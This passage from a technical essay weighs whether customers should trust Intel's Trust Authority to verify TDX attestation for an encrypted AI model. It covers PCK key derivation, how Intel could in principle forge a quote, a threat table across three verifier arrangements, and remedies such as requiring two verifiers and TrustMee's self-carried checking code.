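A customer who distrusts Intel altogether shouldn't use TDX. For other customers, the question is whether Intel's verdict on its own processors deserves less trust than another party's.

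### Why Intel's verifier adds no new party

The company with the encrypted AI model already depends on Intel once it rents a trust domain. If Intel had built a back door into the processor, the quote would look normal and every verifier would accept it. Eisoldt and colleagues describe this as the standard trust model, in which customers trust only the hardware vendor. If the cloud provider issues the verdict, the company has to trust both Intel and the provider. If Intel issues it, the company adds nobody to the list. (A confidential GPU adds NVIDIA either way.)

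Intel would also have difficulty exploiting a false verdict. An attacker needs both the decryption key and the encrypted file to steal the model. The cloud provider stores the file, so a provider that also ran the verifier could approve an unprotected machine, collect the key and decrypt the model without anyone's help. Intel could use a false token to get the key, but it would still need a copy of the file. This protection disappears if the company sends confidential data directly to an attested machine, because an attacker who impersonates that machine receives the data itself.

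The overlap of roles is worse with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Eisoldt and colleagues left them out of their survey because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, so customers have no separate hardware vendor to rely on. Intel's roles overlap too, but Intel doesn't run the server.

An honest company can have a bug in its online service, or an employee who steals a key, while its processors work as designed. This argument doesn't cover those cases because it depends on Intel being a single party that is either honest or dishonest.

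### What running the verifier adds

Whoever holds Trust Authority's signing key can create a token for a machine that doesn't exist, without a processor, a quote or a platform key. A key server that reads only tokens would accept it, because the server never checks the hardware's own signature. Intel acknowledges that a token deserves no more trust than the verifier that issued it and the services behind that verifier.

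Intel's certification system is also an attractive target, since someone who controlled it could certify a false platform key. But the company has to rely on that system anyway. Trust Authority gives an intruder a second system to attack, and breaking into either would be enough.

A fault in Trust Authority could affect every customer at once, on every cloud where they use it. Processor flaws are widespread too, but any software update from Intel could introduce a new flaw in Trust Authority, and customers can't stay on the previous version. A customer who runs DCAP instead can test an update before installing it.

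Intel also learns more about its customers. Each request gives Trust Authority the customer's API key, the quote and any attached data. Intel could use these to work out which customer was running which software, on which platform and when. If the customer checks quotes itself, using stored copies of Intel's collateral, Intel receives none of this.

### Can Intel forge a quote?

CENSUS makes the more serious claim that Intel can derive a platform's private Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) and use it to re-sign altered evidence. If so, the company can't protect itself from a dishonest Intel by ignoring the token and checking the quote.

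CENSUS bases the claim on how the PCK gets its certificate. Normally, the owner of a key generates it, keeps the private half and sends only the public half to a certificate authority. Intel doesn't need the machine to send a public half, because it can calculate one from a secret root key. Whether Intel keeps that root key depends on the server:

| Server | Who creates the root key | Does Intel keep it? | `CachedKeys` flag in the certificate |
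|---|---|---|---|
| One processor | Intel, during manufacture | Yes | Absent |
| Several processors, registered directly with Intel's registration service | The processors, after assembly | Yes | True |
| Several processors, registered through PCS | The processors, after assembly | No, Intel discards it after deriving the PCK | False |

For a single processor, *SinClave* (2023) explains that Intel generates and stores the secret. Sharemind's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation* adds that Intel knows each processor's root key specifically to support attestation. Intel says that on servers with several processors, the processors agree on shared keys and send them to Intel in encrypted form. Intel (2020) defines the `CachedKeys` flag, which shows whether its registration service has stored those keys.

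Intel mentions deriving only the public half of the PCK. But the PCK is an elliptic-curve key, and in simplified form the calculation would normally be:

private key = a number derived from the root key and the platform's version numbers

public key = private key × a fixed point on the curve

Nobody can practically calculate the private key from the public one. But someone who derives the public key from the root key would ordinarily calculate the private key first. The processor also has to derive the private key from the same root key, by a method Intel designed.

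CENSUS is therefore almost certainly right about any platform whose root key Intel keeps. If `CachedKeys` is false, Intel has the root key only while it processes the registration or an updated manifest that the operator sends after a TCB recovery. The customer has to take Intel's word that it deletes the key each time. If Intel does, an intruder who later breaks into its store won't find the key. A Trust Authority policy can't read the flag, so a key server that requires this protection has to check the flag in the platform's certificate.

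CENSUS gets one detail wrong when it describes the private half of the PCK as accessible only to Intel. In its own account of the attestation sequence, an enclave on the server signs with that key, and the TEE.fail team extracted such keys from servers.

With a PCK, Intel could forge a quote as follows:

1. Create a key pair for receiving the secret.
2. Write a quote with the expected measurements, the current nonce and a hash of the new public key.
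3. Generate an attestation key and sign the quote with it.
4. Use the PCK to sign a statement that a genuine quoting enclave holds the attestation key.
5. Attach the platform's existing certificate and send everything to the key server.

Every signature would lead back to Intel's root certificate, so DCAP would accept the quote. Intel wouldn't need the platform's real attestation key, because a verifier accepts any attestation key that the PCK has certified. At most, a recipient that had recorded the platform's usual attestation key might notice a different one. It therefore hardly matters here that sources disagree about whether Intel knows the real key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes TEE vendors in general as knowing that key or the secret behind it, whereas CENSUS traces the key on Intel platforms to a "root seal key" that Intel never stores.

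As the certificate authority, Intel could forge an attestation without reproducing a PCK, by certifying a new key for a processor that never existed. Reproducing a real PCK would make the forgery harder to spot, because a customer who had kept the server's earlier certificate would find the same key in use.

According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), SGX and similar technologies rely on the assumption that the manufacturer doesn't know the root of trust. Intel's design breaks this assumption for the key that certifies evidence, but not for the seal key, which protects stored data. *SinClave* describes the seal key as unknown to Intel, and Intel says that a platform key alone isn't enough to unseal an enclave's data.

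Forging a quote also wouldn't let Intel read the memory of a trust domain that is already running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could add a fake TEE to a network but couldn't necessarily decrypt a genuine one. A fake TEE could still get the decryption key from the company's key server, which gives it to any machine that passes its checks.

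CENSUS calls such an attack unlikely, and there is no public evidence that Intel has ever carried one out.

### Six threats and three arrangements

The table compares three ways to run the company's key server. The server can trust tokens from the cloud provider's verifier, trust tokens from Intel, or check quotes itself with DCAP on a machine the provider doesn't control. The comparison applies only if the company has the right reference values and nobody has physically extracted a platform key, since wrong values or an extracted key could defeat all three.

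| Threat | Cloud provider's verifier | Intel's verifier | Customer uses DCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest host | Succeeds: the host can sign a token for an unprotected machine | Fails: the host can't sign Intel's tokens or forge a quote | Fails: the host can't forge a quote |
| Dishonest Intel | Succeeds: the verifier would accept a quote that Intel forged | Succeeds: Intel can sign a false token without any quote | Succeeds: DCAP would accept a quote that Intel forged |
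| Breach of the verification service | Succeeds: an intruder with the signing key can write tokens | Succeeds: an intruder with the signing key can write tokens | Fails: the customer uses no outside verification service |
| Government order | Succeeds: an order to the host alone is enough | Can succeed: an order to the host alone fails, but Intel could sign a false token | Can succeed: an order to the host alone fails, but Intel could forge a quote |
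| Verifier bug | Can succeed: a false pass could affect all of that verifier's customers | Can succeed: a false pass could affect customers on several clouds | Can succeed: a flaw in DCAP affects each customer until they update |
| Outage | Succeeds: the key server gets no new tokens | Succeeds: the key server gets no new tokens | Mostly fails: checks continue until the stored collateral expires |

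Intel's verifier has a clear advantage over the cloud provider's when the host is dishonest. It has no clear advantage against a breach or an outage of the service, and a customer who uses DCAP largely avoids both. A dishonest Intel can defeat all three arrangements, so that threat is a reason to avoid Intel's processors rather than to prefer Microsoft's or Google's verifier.

A European customer who moves the verdict from Microsoft to Intel still leaves it within reach of American law, because Intel, Microsoft, Google and Amazon are all American companies. But the American government would need help from two companies instead of one to get both the encrypted model and its key.

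### Intel's early case for other verifiers

Intel itself once explained why customers might not want Intel to check their quotes. In an early orientation guide for data centres, Intel gave four reasons to let others build their own verifiers:

- Some organisations run large parts of their networks where software can't reach internet services.
- Some are "risk averse in outsourcing trust decisions to third parties".
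- Distributed applications, such as peer-to-peer networks, benefit from having no single point of verification.
- Some environments have requirements that conflict with the privacy features of EPID, Intel's older signature scheme.

Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation*, a later edition of the guide, repeats the concern about outsourcing trust. Intel added in *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* that large enterprises and service providers had consistently asked to build their own attestation systems.

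According to Intel's *Attestation Services*, SGX now supports only the newer scheme that DCAP uses, so the EPID objection no longer applies. The other three reasons apply to Trust Authority as much as they did to Intel's older service. In the early guide, "third party" meant someone other than Intel who built a verifier, but when Intel announced Project Amber, it used "third-party attestation" for a service that Intel would run.

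Intel can consistently offer both options, since many customers don't want to build a verifier. But its early reasoning supports customers who do. CENSUS similarly recommends direct checks for customers who need tighter control over trust decisions or face regulatory constraints.

With DCAP, those customers don't need Intel's verification service, but they still depend on Intel to sign all the collateral. A data centre can fetch the collateral in advance and cache it, so it doesn't have to contact Intel for each quote. In the early guide, Intel left data centres to build the caching service themselves, but it has since released a reference version.

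A customer who relies on the cloud provider's cache again depends on the host to a small extent. The host can't alter the signed data, but it could keep supplying an older list that hasn't yet expired. The customer might then keep accepting a machine with a newly announced flaw. A key server that needs the latest list can fetch it directly from Intel.

### Intel grades its own processors

Intel decides when a flaw in its own processors counts against a platform. It has a reason to be lenient, since each flaw it announces makes its products look worse and can interrupt its customers' services. The cloud providers whose machines Trust Authority checks also buy Intel's server processors, so a strict policy can inconvenience some of Intel's customers.

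The ÆPIC Leak shows how much can depend on this decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes it as a microcode mistake that left old data in part of an internal register. An attacker with only software access could exploit the flaw to extract secrets and forge attestations. An ordinary check of the TCB status can't identify machines with such a flaw until Intel updates its list.

Trust Authority applies new patch requirements sooner than DCAP does by default, so Intel's own verifier is stricter in this respect. But Intel also decides what counts as a flaw, and it considers physical attacks out of scope. Platforms vulnerable to TEE.fail can therefore keep the status UpToDate. A customer who disagreed and rejected those platforms would have little TDX hardware left to choose from.

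Intel can also gain from being strict. It stops giving a positive status to processors it no longer services, which encourages customers to replace them. There is no evidence that Intel times the end of servicing to sell more processors, and support for old hardware has to end eventually.

Changing verifiers doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because other verifiers also depend on Intel's version data. An independent verifier could refuse a flawed platform before Intel lowered the platform's status, but only if the verifier's operator knew about the flaw and could identify the affected machines.

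In August 2025, Intel announced that the US government would take a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Under the announced terms, the stake was passive, with no board seat or special rights to information. The government could already serve legal orders on Intel, so the shares aren't evidence that it has gained any access to Trust Authority.

In September 2025, NVIDIA agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the two companies announced plans to develop products together. A customer who uses Intel's verifier for the CPU and NVIDIA's for the GPU therefore relies on two companies with commercial ties, but the investment doesn't show that either can influence the other's verdicts.

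### What each remedy removes

Comparing the token with the quote catches copying errors, but it doesn't stop a thief who has Trust Authority's signing key, because the thief can invent a quote to match the token. Only a full check of the quote's signatures would expose the fake.

**Requiring two verifiers to agree** stops a thief who has only one verifier's signing key. The key server could send the same quote to Trust Authority and the cloud provider's verifier, and release the model's key only if both accept it. Trust Authority would reject an unprotected machine that a dishonest host tried to pass off as protected, and the cloud provider's verifier would reject one that an intruder at Trust Authority had approved. But both verifiers would still accept a quote that Intel had forged.

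The second verifier makes the service more likely to go down, because an outage at either verifier stops it. If each verifier is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both are available about 99.8% of the time, and expected downtime in a 30-day month rises from about 43 minutes to 86.

The verifiers can also return different results when there is no attack, because one may apply a new TCB list months before the other. The key server should require both to accept the signatures and report the same measurements, but its owner has to decide in advance which TCB status to follow.

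Two verifiers are most useful if they run different code. If both use Intel's DCAP library, a single flaw in it could make both return a wrong verdict. Adding parties that only relay messages doesn't help either. Patidar and colleagues describe a network in which several validators collect quotes from machines, partly so that no single party can manipulate the results. But the validators don't have Trust Authority API keys, so they forward the quotes to one key broker, which submits them to Intel for verification. The network gives some protection against a dishonest validator, but none against a false verdict from Intel.

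**Customer-held reference values** prevent the verifier or the cloud provider from changing which software is acceptable. Manifold Labs calculates its own values when it builds each virtual machine, so its key broker would ignore any change that Intel or a cloud provider made to a list of approved firmware. But someone who holds Intel's keys could still forge a token or quote containing the values the broker expects.

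### Evidence that carries its own checking code

With Trust Authority, Intel chooses the code that checks a quote, and customers can't inspect it. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, propose letting the evidence bring its own checking program:

1. The attester sends its evidence with a small program, or with an identifier that tells the verifier where to find one.
2. The verifier calculates the program's hash and, if someone has signed the program, checks the signature.
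3. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the system. The program checks the evidence and returns claims about the machine.
4. The verifier compares the claims, and the program's hash or signer, with the policy.
5. The verifier signs a result that includes the program's hash and, if available, the signer's public key.

An attacker could attach a program that approves everything, but the program's hash and signer wouldn't match the policy. The verifier also has to choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could report that it was checking TDX evidence, and the verifier would apply the TDX policy.

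The method lets the relying party require a particular version of the checking code, and it limits the damage from bugs. Trustee, the open-source verifier underlying TrustMee, has 11 built-in modules for different kinds of evidence, and a serious flaw in one could compromise the checks for all of them. In TrustMee, a faulty program can still give wrong results for its own platform, but it can't reach the verifier's signing key unless it escapes the sandbox.

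The team tested the method with TDX, SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel's DCAP library was hard to adapt, so they used a separate Rust library for TDX and SGX. With the programs already loaded, the TDX and SGX checks ran 3.3% and 6.7% faster than Trustee's existing versions, so speed needn't be an obstacle. The Rust library could also help a customer who wants two verifiers that don't share Intel's code.

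TrustMee doesn't remove the need to trust the verifier's operator. Someone who stole the operator's signing key could write a false result and include the hash of an approved program. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues also acknowledge that an approved program can contain mistakes, and that the method can't detect false endorsements from a compromised vendor. They expect that the TEE vendor will normally sign the program, so Intel might still write the code that checks Intel's evidence.

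Protecting against a dishonest Intel requires a root of trust from another company. For example, a customer could split a secret between an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that someone who forged Intel evidence would get only one part. This can work for a stored key but is much harder for an AI model that has to run on a single server.
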